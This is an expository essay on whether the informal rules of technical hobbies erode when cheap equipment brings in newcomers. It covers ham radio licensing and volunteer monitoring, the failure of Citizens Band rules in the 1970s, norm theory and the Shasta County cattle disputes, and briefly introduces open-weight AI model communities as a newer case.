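# How the informal rules of technical hobbies fare when the technology reaches the mass market

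## What are the informal rules of a technical hobby, and what would count as erosion?

A technical hobby is a pastime built around equipment that takes some skill to use and can harm or annoy people outside the pastime, such as a radio transmitter, a rocket motor, or a flying machine. Such hobbies have mostly started with a small circle of enthusiasts who worked out how to behave and taught their customs to whoever joined. Cheap equipment then brought in far more people than the old members could teach. Whether the customs then erode, as observers often assume, is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as erosion.

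Most of the evidence comes from five older, largely American communities. Amateur or "ham" radio hobbyists talk over the air from their own stations; the US government has licensed them since 1912, and they now number roughly three quarters of a million. Citizens Band (CB) radio, a short-range voice service that the United States opened to the general public in 1958, grew to millions of users in the mid-1970s. Model rocketry took shape in the late 1950s and spread through schools, and hobbyists count hundreds of millions of launches since. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American model aircraft association, dates from 1936 and had somewhat under 200,000 members when cheap camera drones arrived in the 2010s; by early 2018 the federal drone register had passed a million entries. Usenet, a network of text discussion groups, linked a few universities in 1980. Home users joined in large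 numbers from about 1993, an influx that veterans named the Eternal September.

The newest case is the community around open-weight AI models. A model that writes text or draws pictures is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, set by training on examples. A company keeps a closed model on its own machines, and customers send requests to it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change what it does. For example, a hobbyist might fine-tune a general picture model on the work of one illustrator. An adapter (the common type is called LoRA) is a small file of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it, so people can trade a modification without copying the whole model. They do much of this trading on model hubs, which are sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai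 for publishing and downloading models. Hugging Face alone listed more than two million models by late 2025.

### Six terms

An informal norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow and that they enforce themselves, without a court or agency. For example, a ham radio operator listens before transmitting and asks whether anyone is using the frequency. A written rule appears in a law, a club code or a site's terms of use. The American model rocket safety code requires flyers to ignite the motor electrically and from a stated distance.

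An entry test is an exam or other proof of skill required before taking part, such as the 35-question multiple-choice exam for the most basic US ham licence. Peer oversight means members watching, correcting, reporting or excluding other members. For example, an experienced pilot at a flying field tells a beginner to stop circling over the car park, and the club bars the beginner who keeps doing it. Supply control is a rule that applies to those who make, sell or host a product, not to its users. For example, dealers in rocket motors sell the most powerful ones only to adults who hold a certification.

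Traceability is the ability to link an act to the person who did it. Anyone can look up a ham's call sign in a public database and find the operator's name. It is hard to imagine how people who cannot see each other could oversee one another without traceability, though it prohibits nothing by itself.

### Why people keep a rule that no agency enforces

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, breaks a social norm into three parts. *Empirical expectations* are people's beliefs that enough of the relevant group follows the rule. *Normative expectations* are their beliefs that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. The third part is a *conditional preference* to comply as long as both beliefs hold. The definition does not require personal approval of the rule. Bicchieri predicts that people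 will act on the group's perceived opinion when it conflicts with their own.

The conditional part distinguishes a social norm from a moral rule or a convention. A moral rule binds people regardless of what others do. To follow a convention, such as which greeting to use, people need only believe that others follow it, because anyone who deviates mostly hurts himself. Social norms cover cases in which a person can gain by breaking the rule.

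Bicchieri uses a pair of games to show what a norm does in such cases. The games also apply to two ham operators who want the same frequency, each of whom can wait or barge in. The table ranks the outcomes from one operator's point of view.

| What happens | Rank with no norm | Rank once a norm exists |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait their turn | second | best |
| This operator barges in, the other waits | best | third |
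| Both barge in | third | second |
| This operator waits, the other barges in | worst | worst |

Without a norm, each operator does better by barging in, whatever the other does. Barging in brings the best outcome instead of the second best if the other waits, and the third best instead of the worst if the other also barges in. Both therefore barge in and get their third choice, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A norm attaches disapproval to barging in on someone who waits, which lowers that outcome from best to third. Waiting is then the best reply to waiting, but barging in is still the best reply to barging in. The group therefore has two stable states, one where everybody complies and one where nobody does, and only the members' expectations of each other keep it in the first.

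This is why a flood of newcomers could matter even if they are decent people. They arrive without the expectations, and everyone else revises their beliefs about the rules after seeing how the newcomers behave. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) tested this kind of revision with a scenario about littering. Participants who saw somebody drop litter thought it less likely that a rule against littering existed, and their belief recovered when they then saw somebody enforce the rule. This suggests that a visible rebuke can also restore bystanders' belief in a rule.

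*Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough estimate of erosion from a laboratory experiment with 842 University of Pennsylvania students. Each student decided twenty times whether to give money to a charity, take money from it or do neither. Students who saw nobody else's choices kept their donations steady. Students who saw others' choices donated about 20% less than this baseline, because they gave less after watching others take but did not give more after watching others give. In a further group, each student also learned whether the others had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. With this small sign of having something in common, students responded to good examples as well as bad, and their average giving did not differ significantly from the baseline.

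The result applies only loosely to hobbies. The groups had two or four members, nobody could punish anybody, and the researchers note that they lacked a control for the effect of seeing extra information on the screen. Still, it suggests that the number of newcomers may matter less than whether old and new members regard each other as the same sort of person. Size alone is also a poor predictor, since norms that begin in small, close-knit groups often spread well beyond them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out.

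### Cheap enforcement in cattle country

People expect disapproval for breaking an informal rule only if others sometimes show it. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson (1986) studied how neighbours enforced such rules in the foothills of Shasta County, northern California, where cattle stray onto other people's land. In areas legally designated "open range", a rancher owed nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land, while in "closed range" he was liable for all of it. Ellickson found that this distinction made no difference to how neighbours settled their disputes. Nearly everyone believed that owners are responsible for what their animals do and that neighbours should put up with small losses. An insurance adjuster whose company covered most of the county's ranchers could not recall one rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years.

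The system depended on neighbours dealing with each other repeatedly. They shared water, fences, controlled burns and a volunteer fire department, and they expected to go on doing so. Each could keep a rough mental account of who owed whom, and let a debt over hay offset a debt over water. If someone fell too far behind, his neighbours first gossiped about him, then perhaps threatened his animals, and sometimes shot one. After that they complained to county officials, then made informal claims for money, and sued only as a last resort. Gossip takes almost no effort, and it works on anyone who cares about his reputation. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared pastures and fisheries, put similar weight on members monitoring each other.

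Shasta County is a useful comparison because it was filling up with strangers. The census division that contains the study area grew from 3,049 people in 1970 to 6,784 in 1980. Many of the new residents were retirees or young families from the cities, living on plots of five to forty acres. The norms held, and the newcomers, who admired the ranchers and lived among them, took up gossip and even violence against stray cattle as the ranchers did. But they also telephoned the county to complain, which long-established ranchers almost never did except over rustling. Part of the reason may be that the new residents were less often able to read the brands that identify a cow's owner. That doesn't explain all of it, since the county's animal control officer reckoned that half the callers knew whose animal it was.

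Gossip also may not work on people who don't care about their reputation. Frank Ellis, a large rancher whose cattle wandered through the Oak Run area, did not care what his neighbours thought. They tried gossip, then complained to the county Cattlemen's Association in the hope that he cared what other ranchers thought. He didn't, and one neighbour ended up suing him. In an influx of newcomers, a few people like Ellis with powerful enough equipment are enough to cause trouble that gossip cannot stop.

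### Five things "erosion" can mean

"Erosion" can refer to at least five different developments, and a hobby can undergo one without the others. Someone could fairly describe Shasta County in 1982, for example, as either a success or a decline.

The plainest sense of erosion is **more breaches per user**, which people often confuse with more breaches in total. Suppose 1,000 members break a rule 2% of the time, and later 100,000 members break it 1% of the time. Total breaches have risen fiftyfold, but the average member breaks the rule half as often. To show this kind of erosion, a researcher needs samples of ordinary conduct from before and after the influx, coded in the same way. For example, they could choose random hours on a radio band and count the transmissions that lack a call sign. Enforcement records are a poor substitute because they vary with enforcers' effort. A flat trend is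 also less reassuring than it looks, because compliance may change suddenly. *The propensity for disobedience* (2026), a mathematical study of compliance, distinguishes conditions under which change is gradual from those under which it is sudden, and the two stable states in Bicchieri's game also suggest that sudden change is possible.

Erosion could mean more harm per use, measured as injuries per launch or collisions per thousand flying hours, with some allowance for severity. Harm can rise even if hobbyists behave as they always have, because the equipment has changed. A moment's carelessness is more dangerous with a drone near a runway than with a balsa glider. Harm can also fall while rule-breaking spreads, if manufacturers make the product safer. The rate is usually hard to calculate because agencies count accidents but hardly anyone counts uneventful flights.

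A community's informal rules may be eroding even if members break them no more often than before, because enforcing them may take more work. Moderators' hours per thousand posts and the rate at which volunteers quit would help measure this strain. Ellickson's ladder of remedies suggests another measure, the share of disputes that members settle among themselves rather than take to officials or courts. By that measure, Shasta County's rules probably did erode somewhat in the 1970s, because the people who called county officials were mostly newcomers and there were many more newcomers than before. Ellickson has no earlier figures to check this against.

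**A change in what the norm says.** If a flying club once frowned on piloting through an onboard camera and now hosts races for it, the club has revised its norm, though an observer still applying the old rule would record a collapse. Researchers can tell revision from disobedience by asking members separately what they think others do and what they think others believe one ought to do. Bicchieri's team did this for their charity game, using separate participants, and found that people recognised a norm against taking the money. If a hobby's members still name the old rule while breaking it, compliance has fallen but the norm survives, at least for a while. If they no longer name it, the norm has disappeared or been replaced. The survey should also ask for private opinions, because members sometimes keep up a rule that most of them dislike, each assuming that the rest believe in it. Such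 a norm can look stable but collapse quickly once members learn that most others dislike it too and trust each other to act on that.

More complaints from old members would not be enough to show erosion. Veterans of almost any group say that standards have slipped, and there is good reason to discount them. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 survey questions, asked of some 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether people were becoming less moral. A majority reported decline on 84% of the questions, and the proportion of people reporting decline barely changed over the seventy years. Yet when surveys asked how the people around them were behaving at the time, the answers did not worsen from decade to decade. Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to two biases: people hear more bad news than good about the present, and the bad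 parts of the past fade in memory. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* reran one of their experiments, and all four of its findings held up.

Changing standards of judgement may add to the effect. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes work in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple, and began to call purplish dots blue as blue ones became rare. Long-time members of a hobby where bad behaviour is rare might similarly become outraged by things that nobody would once have noticed. However, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity more typically makes observers slower to report a thing, and that feedback on their accuracy can change the direction of the bias.

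The veterans could still be right. General surveys about kindness and honesty are weak evidence about whether people talk over each other on a radio band, and ratings could stay steady through a real decline if the raters' standards fell along with conduct. Mastroianni and Gilbert also found that the illusion of decline weakens, vanishes or even reverses when people judge those they know well. So when a hobby grows from a few hundred acquaintances to a million strangers, its old members become most prone to the illusion just when their norms may really be eroding. To tell the illusion from real erosion, researchers would need yearly ratings of the group's current conduct from both new and old members, along with a count of what people actually did.

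## Did the licence exam keep ham radio's rules alive?

Indirect evidence suggests that the difficulty of the licence exam did less to keep ham radio's rules alive than many hams believed. The call sign that comes with a licence, and the government's power to take the licence away, probably mattered more. Anyone with a suitable receiver can listen in on ham radio, so breaches should be easier to count there than among pilots at a flying field. But nobody seems to have kept a steady count while the number of American licences grew from 87,000 in 1950 to about 735,000 in 2026.

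### How strangers share a band

Hams transmit in bands, ranges of frequencies that the government sets aside for them, and no ham owns a channel. On the shortwave bands a signal can cross an ocean, so one careless operator may disturb people on several continents. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio, now issues three classes of licence. The Technician licence has the easiest exam and lets hams use every ham band above 50 MHz, where signals mostly stay local, but only small parts of the shortwave bands. Hams who pass a second exam, for the General licence, may use most of the rest, and those who pass a third, for the Extra licence, may use all of it.

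Some of the order on the ham bands comes from law. A station must transmit its call sign at least every ten minutes during a conversation and again at the end. The rules also forbid deliberate interference and require "good amateur practice" without defining it. Hams rely on customs for the details. They listen before transmitting, and they agree on band plans, which divide a band among Morse code, voice and data more finely than the law does. An operator who ignores a band plan may not break a specific regulation, but other hams are likely to complain.

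The historian of technology Kristen Haring, in *The Rich History of Ham Radio Culture*, describes how newcomers learned these rules in the mid-twentieth century. Most handbooks had a chapter on etiquette alongside the electronics. The best-known list of good conduct was the Amateur's Code, which the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the hobby's national association, has printed at the front of its annual handbook since the 1920s. The code lists six adjectives and explains each one. A "progressive" ham, for example, kept his station technically up to date. A "gentlemanly" one honoured the promises that the League made to the government on his behalf, so the code also helped the League's lobbying. Newspapers often reprinted it as if it were a neutral description of hams.

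Clubs did the rest of the teaching. The Los Angeles area alone had more than thirty in the 1950s. *CQ*, a magazine for hams, urged clubs to teach new licence holders "the traditions of our game" as well as technique. Newcomers picked up the jargon over coffee and doughnuts.

The call sign gave each ham a reputation to lose. Club newsletters often used call signs in place of names, and an experienced ham could tell a veteran from a newcomer by the form of the sign. Hams also confirmed conversations by exchanging postcards. When a card sent to one operator came back marked "addressee unknown", a club in northern California suspected the operator of using false credentials and printed a warning.

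Haring retells a story from *CQ* in which a teenager with only a receiver embarrassed a ham by repeating private things he had overheard. The author proposed helping the boy study for a licence. Once he was on the air, others would know as much about him as he knew about them, so he would have reason to be discreet. The story is probably too neat, but the reasoning resembles that of the Shasta County ranchers, who behaved well towards neighbours who could repay them in kind.

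### From a rebuke to a federal letter

Hams have long boasted that they police themselves, and the magazine *CQ* credited the "weight and influence of amateur approval" with keeping operators in line. This policing could be harsh. In the early 1950s, Myron Premus, a ham from the Buffalo area, scolded other operators on the air for drifting off frequency and similar faults, calling them "louse", "jerk" and "hollow head". He also interfered with people using Morse code, which he and others wanted to keep out of part of the band. Another ham reported him, and the FCC looked into whether to renew his licence.

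Other hams defended Premus by arguing that name-calling was their strongest punishment for bad operators, because only the government could take away a licence. The FCC accepted that the bad operating had provoked him. Hams could shame one another, but the shaming could itself become a nuisance.

The League later organised the listening through its Official Observers, volunteers who monitored the bands and mailed notices to hams they heard breaking the rules or operating especially well. There were 744 observers in March 2017, but only about a quarter had been sending in their monthly reports. Hollingsworth, Mileshosky and colleagues (2018), in *ARRL Official Observer Program Study Committee Final Report and Recommendations*, attributed the observers' low morale to the FCC's inability to act on cases. The FCC had closed many of its field offices and cut its field staff. Observers also worried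 about retaliation from the people they wrote to, which had occasionally happened.

This is the best evidence against the idea that hams can enforce their rules alone. The observers still had their receivers, their League and their call signs, but most stopped reporting when their reports led to nothing.

The League's board voted in July 2018 to replace the observers with Volunteer Monitors, at the FCC's request according to ARRL (2018). The League planned to accredit no more than 250 monitors, for three years at a time. The monitors took over in 2020, according to a ham who posts under the call sign AK9R (2025). They are anonymous to the people they monitor. They send what they hear to a coordinator, who may issue an Advisory Notice. The notice has no legal force and is an attempt to settle the matter before anyone asks the FCC to step in. If the breaches continue, the League can refer the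 case to the FCC, which gives such cases priority but makes the final decision.

The figures are patchy. By mid-2026 ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* listed all the monitors' places as full, but the League had posted a summary of that year's activity for January only. It does not appear to publish a running total of notices or of the FCC actions that followed. Older monthly reports give a sense of scale. Monitors listened for about 3,900 hours in the month covered by ARRL's *February 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021), and the coordinator issued ten notices, or one for roughly every 390 hours. ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists 5,746 hours for July, the most since the programme began.

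Ten notices a month among some three-quarters of a million licence holders does not show that operators rarely break the rules, because monitors choose where to listen and the coordinator chooses when to send a notice. After one contest in March 2021, 21 operators in 14 states received notices because their signals spilled over the edge of a voice segment, according to ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021). That is twice the total for all of February, and it mostly reflects a decision to check one band edge on one busy weekend.

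This Week in Amateur Radio's *Volunteer Monitor Program Cautions Against Operating Beyond License Privileges* (2022) explains that many notices go to people operating beyond their licence class. Often these are Technicians using FT8, a system in which computers exchange very short messages, on shortwave bands where their licence doesn't allow it. AK9R noted in 2025 that the problem kept recurring, and suggested that people who teach classes and run exam sessions remind new Technicians of their limits. The cause looks more like ignorance than defiance. FT8 users gather by custom on a few well-known frequencies, so a Technician who joins them on one of these bands breaks the law by following the custom.

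Experienced hams break rules too. ARRL's *October 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists four operators whose voice signals took up too much bandwidth on two shortwave bands. Voice operation there requires at least a General licence, so they had presumably passed more than one exam, and one of them had been in trouble before. The contest offenders used voice on one of the same bands. Nothing in the reports suggests that passing a harder exam makes hams careful about their neighbours' frequencies.

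### What the FCC adds

If a ham ignores the notices, the government can withhold his licence. In 2021 the FCC told a General-class ham in Pennsylvania that it would hold up his renewal while it reviewed the monitors' complaints. He withdrew the application and lost the right to transmit, without being fined or taken to court. The same year the League warned a Texan that it was referring his case to the FCC, so that the agency could revoke his licence or remove his voice privileges.

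The FCC also acts by letter. In September 2025 it issued a notice of violation to a licensed ham in Florida for unauthorised one-way transmissions and for refusing to let agents inspect his station, as This Week in Amateur Radio (2026) reported. The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026) concerns a harder case, a man in the Los Angeles area with no licence. Licensed hams had complained about a station interfering on one of their frequencies. It had no call sign to look up, so agents used direction-finding equipment to trace the signal to his home in early March 2026. The FCC sent a warning letter on 28 May and gave him ten days to respond. He had no licence to lose, so the FCC threatened him with fines, seizure of the equipment and prison.

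Fines have since become harder to collect. *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (Coats, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that FCC fines are constitutional but not binding, and that a company that refuses to pay can insist on a jury trial. The same presumably applies to individuals. The ruling is about fines, so the FCC probably keeps its power over licences, which would give it more leverage over licensed hams than over people who never applied.

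The League argues that a small amount of enforcement has a large effect. In a 2017 briefing for the FCC, which Hollingsworth and colleagues reprinted, it claimed that hams have a long record of scrupulous compliance and that a very few offenders cause most of the visible trouble. It said that neither the League nor other hams can control those few, and that the longer they go without visible punishment, the more likely others are to copy them. These offenders resemble Frank Ellis, the Shasta County rancher who didn't care what anyone thought of him. The League's worry about copying fits Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm only as long as they expect others to.

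In support of this, the League said that the FCC did almost no enforcement on the ham bands in the years before 1998 and that deliberate interference "grew exponentially". The FCC then put one official in charge of enforcement and publicised his work, which the League judged effective. The briefing gives no counts to support this account. Neither the League nor Hollingsworth was neutral, since the League was asking for more enforcement at the time and Hollingsworth had been the FCC's special counsel for ham radio enforcement.

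### Easier entry, step by step

The largest influx of newcomers in decades also came in those years before 1998, so there is an obvious alternative to the League's account. ARRL's *License Timetable* lists the number of licences alongside each change in the entry rules. The table below draws on it, except for the last figure, which comes from ARRL's *FCC License Counts* (2026).

| Change | Licences before | Licences after | Growth |
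|---|---|---|---|
| One-year beginner's licence (Novice), 1951 | 87,000 (1950) | 150,000 (1955) | 72% |
| Volunteers run the exams, 1983–84 | 393,353 (1980) | 502,677 (1990) | 28% |
| First licence without Morse code, 1991 | 502,677 (1990) | 705,994 (1995) | 40% |
| Slower Morse test for the higher licences, 1999 | 677,392 (1999) | 671,837 (2004) | −1% |
| End of the Morse test, 2007 | 656,068 (2006) | 702,056 (2011) | 7% |
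| Cheap imported handhelds, from about 2012 | 702,056 (2011) | 742,787 (2016) | 6% |
| No comparable change | 742,787 (2016) | 735,304 (April 2026) | −1% |

The early totals are rough. ARRL's *2012 Marks All-Time High for Amateur Radio Licenses* (2013) used printed directories and put the December 1991 total at 494,000, about a tenth below the timetable's figure for that year. All the totals include people who no longer transmit.

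Until the 1980s FCC staff gave most of the exams. Congress and the FCC then let experienced hams give them, and from 1986 the volunteers also maintained the question pool. By the end of 2012 the League alone had 36,682 accredited examiners, who ran 6,831 sessions that year. The question pool is public, so a candidate can memorise the answers, and hams have complained about this ever since. But a newcomer now meets several established hams before getting a call sign, which did not necessarily happen when a federal employee marked the paper.

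In 1991 the FCC stopped requiring Morse code for the Technician licence. The number of licences grew by about 17,000 a year in the late 1980s and by about 41,000 a year in the early 1990s. These newcomers could use only the higher bands, where signals rarely travel far, so most veterans on the shortwave bands would not have met them on the air.

Dropping the last Morse test in 2007 had a smaller effect. The FCC received 176,826 applications that year, the most ever, according to ARRL's *Amateur Radio Showing Steady Growth in the US* (2014). But the number of licences fell by 226, so most of the applicants were presumably existing hams renewing or moving up a class. The number then grew steadily to 755,430 by the end of 2018 (ARRL, *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018*, 2019).

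Then Chinese-made handheld radios, the best known under the Baofeng brand, cut the price of a usable transmitter to a few tens of dollars. Buyers need no licence to order one online, and nothing in the radio checks for a call sign before it transmits. The licence totals are therefore a poor measure of this change, because they leave out buyers who never took the exam.

The number of hams has fallen since 2018, mainly in the entry class, Technician. Technician licences fell from 384,145 to 361,436 by April 2026, while General and Extra licences rose. In *The Case of The Shrinking Technicians*, Witte suspects that many Technicians are dabblers who will let the licence lapse rather than pay the $35 fee that the FCC introduced in April 2022, although he notes that the decline began before the fee.

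None of these steps came with a measurement of breaches before and after, so nobody can show whether easier entry made conduct worse. The best available comparison is between the two periods when the League complained most. In the 1990s newcomers were pouring in and enforcement had lapsed, so either could explain more interference. In July 2015 the League's board again declared better enforcement "an issue of the highest urgency". The number of licences was growing by only about 1% a year, but the FCC was cutting back its field operations. Enforcement was weak in both periods, but newcomers rushed in only during the first. That favours the League's explanation, though two episodes described by an interested party are thin evidence. Cheap handhelds were also spreading by 2015, which makes the second period harder to interpret.

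The exam may still have helped by slowing the arrival of newcomers. Since 1950 the number of licences has never grown by much more than a tenth a year over any period in the timetable. Clubs and examiners could plausibly teach newcomers at that rate. An exam that took a few evenings' study would slow growth about as well as one that took months of Morse practice. Slower growth would also explain why hams fared better than users of Citizens Band, which required a government licence but no exam.

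### Whom the fraternity kept out

Hams who wanted to keep the Morse test said that it selected for commitment. The growth after 1991 suggests that it did turn people away. But Haring found that the typical ham after the Second World War already spent about twice as much time talking as sending code, and in 1957 only about 5% used nothing but code. The FCC was screening people for a skill that many of them would seldom use. Nor did learning Morse make them considerate. Premus, who harassed people for using it, would already have had to pass the test himself.

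Opposition to the change was still fierce, and supporters of the test called themselves the "know code" movement. Haring treats Morse as a badge of membership as much as a way of communicating. Hams used its abbreviations in ordinary speech, which baffled outsiders. *CQ* defended the jargon in the late 1960s partly because it set hams apart from Citizens Band users. Yet many hams objected when the FCC ranked them by skill. In the 1960s the agency expanded a scheme that gave extra privileges for harder exams. One man who wrote to *CQ* wanted to "junk the snob appeal", and the magazine guessed that licensed hams as a whole would have voted the scheme down by nearly three to one.

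Other barriers besides the exam kept people out of ham radio, and for some groups they mattered more. In her encyclopedia entry *Amateur Radio*, Haring estimates that 95 to 99 percent of hams were male, and that a similar share were probably white. They tended to have more schooling and more money than their neighbours. The exam had no questions about sex or race, but the hobby's own customs helped exclude people. One was the rule against discussing politics, which hams adopted to avoid quarrels that might bring tighter regulation. They also used it against religious and ethnic clubs, which they derided as "political".

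Women who did get a licence often had a hard time. *Still on the Radio*, Michele Hilmes's review of Haring's book in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that men disparaged them on the air and discouraged them from joining. *The "Freer Men" of Ham Radio* (2003), an article about the hobby in mid-century homes, describes the radio room as a place where men sought privacy from households that women ran. Some women policed the hobby too. In 1948 one licensed woman complained in print about unlicensed wives and girlfriends chattering on the voice bands.

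The charge of gatekeeping is therefore well founded for the period Haring studied, and it applies to peer oversight at least as much as to the exam. Members who rebuke people for talking too close to someone else's frequency can as easily rebuke them for sounding wrong. It is harder to tell how often this still happens. Today's notices mostly cite written rules, which leaves less room for personal taste. Repeaters, the relay stations that extend the range of handheld radios, are a partial exception, because the people who run them can tell someone to stay off. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) includes notices to two Californians for interfering with repeaters after being asked to stop using them. Those requests may have been entirely reasonable, but an outsider cannot check.

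The monitors also send commendations to encourage operators. In the first three months of 2020 they commended seventeen, some of them newcomers, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program Recognizes Good Operators* (2020). One was a 13-year-old in North Carolina, commended for operating in Morse code, which the FCC had stopped testing at about the time the child was born.

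## Why were the rules of Citizens Band radio ignored although it was licensed too?

Users of Citizens Band (CB) ignored its rules mainly because the rules banned friendly conversation, which most people wanted the radios for, and because listeners could seldom identify rule-breakers. CB is the closest thing to a control case for ham radio because the FCC regulated both services in the same decades and required a licence for each, but only hams had to pass an exam.

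CB differed from amateur radio in more than the lack of an exam. CB sets were cheap, many were installed in trucks, and hams already had decades of clubs and handbooks when CB began. CB therefore shows that a licence alone does not make people follow rules, but not that an exam would have done so.

### A ban on chatting

The FCC opened CB in 1958 on frequencies it took from the hams. An earlier radio service for the public had attracted only about 40,000 licences, partly because the equipment cost too much. The new service was for business messages, necessary personal messages and certain emergencies, according to *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. A plumber could radio his van but could not spend the evening talking to a stranger across town.

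The FCC's rules against hobby talk became stricter and more explicit over time. Rosenthal (1978) traced their history for the federal civil defence agency in *The Role of the Citizens Band Radio Service and Travelers Information Stations*. The 1958 rules banned hobby talk only by implication. In 1960 the FCC banned it outright, along with calling for a reply from anyone listening, which is how many ham conversations start. In 1965 it limited conversations between different licence holders to seven channels and to five minutes, followed by five minutes of silence.

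These rules never took hold. Users began chatting almost at once, and by the early 1960s many had replaced their call signs with nicknames, or "handles". One FCC commissioner threatened to take the frequencies back. Breaches were common enough that the FCC began experimenting with travelling enforcement teams in 1968, although the number of licences stayed between about 840,000 and 890,000 from that year to 1973. Rule-breaking was therefore common before the crowds of the mid-1970s arrived. But CB had never had a small founding circle, since it had nearly 700,000 licences by the end of 1964. In Bicchieri's terms, its users never came to expect that others would comply.

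CB still had informal norms. During the oil shortage of 1973, truck drivers used their radios to tell each other where to find fuel and where the police were checking speeds. Drivers who would probably never meet again gave each other useful information for free. But of the 45 states that answered GAO's questions, 42 reported that people used CB to break the law or avoid the police, and officials in only two thought that its benefits far outweighed its disadvantages.

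The chatting also drove away some of the people for whom the FCC had created the service. GAO sent a questionnaire to business users whose licences were about to expire and got 339 usable replies. Of those who answered each question, 62% got through on the first attempt half the time or less, and 31% did not intend to renew. Of those not renewing, 80% cited congestion from chat, and 37% cited malicious interference, profanity and rudeness. The sample is small and covers only businesses, but it suggests that congestion drove away more users than malicious or rude behaviour did, and that the users with most reason to defend the rules were leaving.

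### Licensed and anonymous

The number of CB licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first six months of 1975. Applicants did not have to show that they needed a radio or knew the rules, and an FCC official said an examiner could spend only about two minutes on each application. New users had to seek out the rules themselves, and a copy cost $5.35, more than the licence, which by then cost $4.

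The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB in the fiscal year that ended in June 1975, more than half of all its complaints about radio interference. In the previous year, six of the more than a hundred CB regulations accounted for about 70% of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited.

| Rule broken, fiscal 1974 | Violations cited | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the station by call sign | 2,398 | 25% |
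| Use the correct channel | 1,247 | 13% |
| Keep to the time limits | 1,054 | 11% |
| No hobby talk | 874 | 9% |
| No transmissions about testing equipment | 692 | 7% |
| Keep the antenna below the height limit | 535 | 6% |

The table probably understates how often people left out their call signs, because the FCC could not cite stations that it failed to identify. Rosenthal describes a better measure, an FCC check of eight cities, which found that about 95% of operators were breaking some rule and about 94% were not using a call sign. Rosenthal dates the check to June 1976, but the FCC published it in April of that year, so it more likely took place in 1975. Similar samples of ordinary conduct on ham radio would help settle whether its customs have declined. The CB check cannot show a trend, because there is no earlier CB sample to compare it with.

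Many of these people had no call sign to give. When the FCC inspected trucks fitted with CB, it found that nearly 57% of the operators were unlicensed. The rate was probably lower among other users, and Rosenthal reports an estimate of about 40% for all CB users in 1974 and 1975. Even if 40% of the operators in the eight cities were unlicensed, at most about one licence holder in ten was using a call sign.

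Part of the explanation is that the ban on chat discouraged people from using their call signs, since anyone who did so while chatting illegally gave the FCC the evidence it needed for a fine. Rosenthal suggests a more innocent reason for using handles, that they are easier to make out through noise and interference than call signs. Both reasons are plausible. Handles remained common after the FCC stopped prohibiting chat, which suggests that people did not use them only to avoid fines.

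### One fine for every 950 licences

The FCC had little means of deterring offenders. It planned 13 travelling teams of engineers with direction-finding equipment, but budget limits held it to four by the end of 1974. A team spent several evenings in a city, and finding one offender could take an hour. Even if each team found two offenders an hour, for four hours an evening and 200 evenings a year, four teams would find 6,400 people a year, and all 13 would find about 20,800, or roughly one for every fifty licences.

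Offenders whom the engineers did find faced small penalties. In fiscal 1974 the FCC assessed 1,159 fines and collected $55,011. Rosenthal gives 932,000 licences for May 1974, near the end of that fiscal year, which works out at about one fine per 800 licences and 6 cents collected per licence. The count of roughly 1.1 million from the end of 1974, six months after the fiscal year closed, gives about one fine per 950 licences and 5 cents per licence.

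The FCC collected only about a fifth of the fines it assessed that year. Until June 1975, it routinely reduced $100 fines to $25. If someone refused to pay, it could refer the case to the Justice Department, but it seldom did because federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue such small sums. The department's Office of Legal Counsel had already described the rules as "virtually unenforceable" in *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (1974), explaining that prosecutors and courts regarded violations as harmless.

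The law also favoured people who had never applied for a licence. The FCC could fine only licensed operators. It usually sent unlicensed ones a warning letter and referred only the most serious cases for criminal prosecution. The threat of losing a licence meant little to someone who could go on transmitting without one.

The small number of people the FCC punished may not explain why CB's rules failed. At the pace they kept in February 2021, ham radio's volunteer monitors would send only about one notice a year for every 6,000 licences, and a notice carries no fine. The CB and ham figures come from different decades, and hams have more to lose if a case goes further. Even so, the comparison suggests that a little enforcement can support a rule that most people already follow, but that even much more has no noticeable effect on a band where nearly everyone breaks the rule.

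There is some evidence that concentrated enforcement could have worked locally. Rosenthal reports that the 1968 trial teams held violations down for a while after they left town. Later FCC studies favoured visiting the same place twice within six months, and found criminal cases with heavy press coverage even more cost-effective. The FCC could not afford the return visits. GAO doubted the later teams' results, partly because the FCC often took its "after" measurements on Sunday evenings, when people may use CB differently.

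### A call sign that sends itself

In February 1975 the FCC proposed a way to identify CB radios whose users did not give their call signs. Every new set would contain an automatic transmitter identification system, a circuit that sends out a code with each transmission, so that engineers could tell which radio they were hearing. Drones in the United States now broadcast a similar identifier, called Remote ID.

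The FCC listed several weaknesses in its own proposal. A code would identify a radio and not a person, so the agency would have to register every owner and update the registration whenever a set was sold. It did not plan to modify the sets already in use, many of whose makers had gone out of business, and expected that most CB radios would not carry the circuit for six to eight years. Some owners would disable the circuit, which would also raise the price of new radios during a recession.

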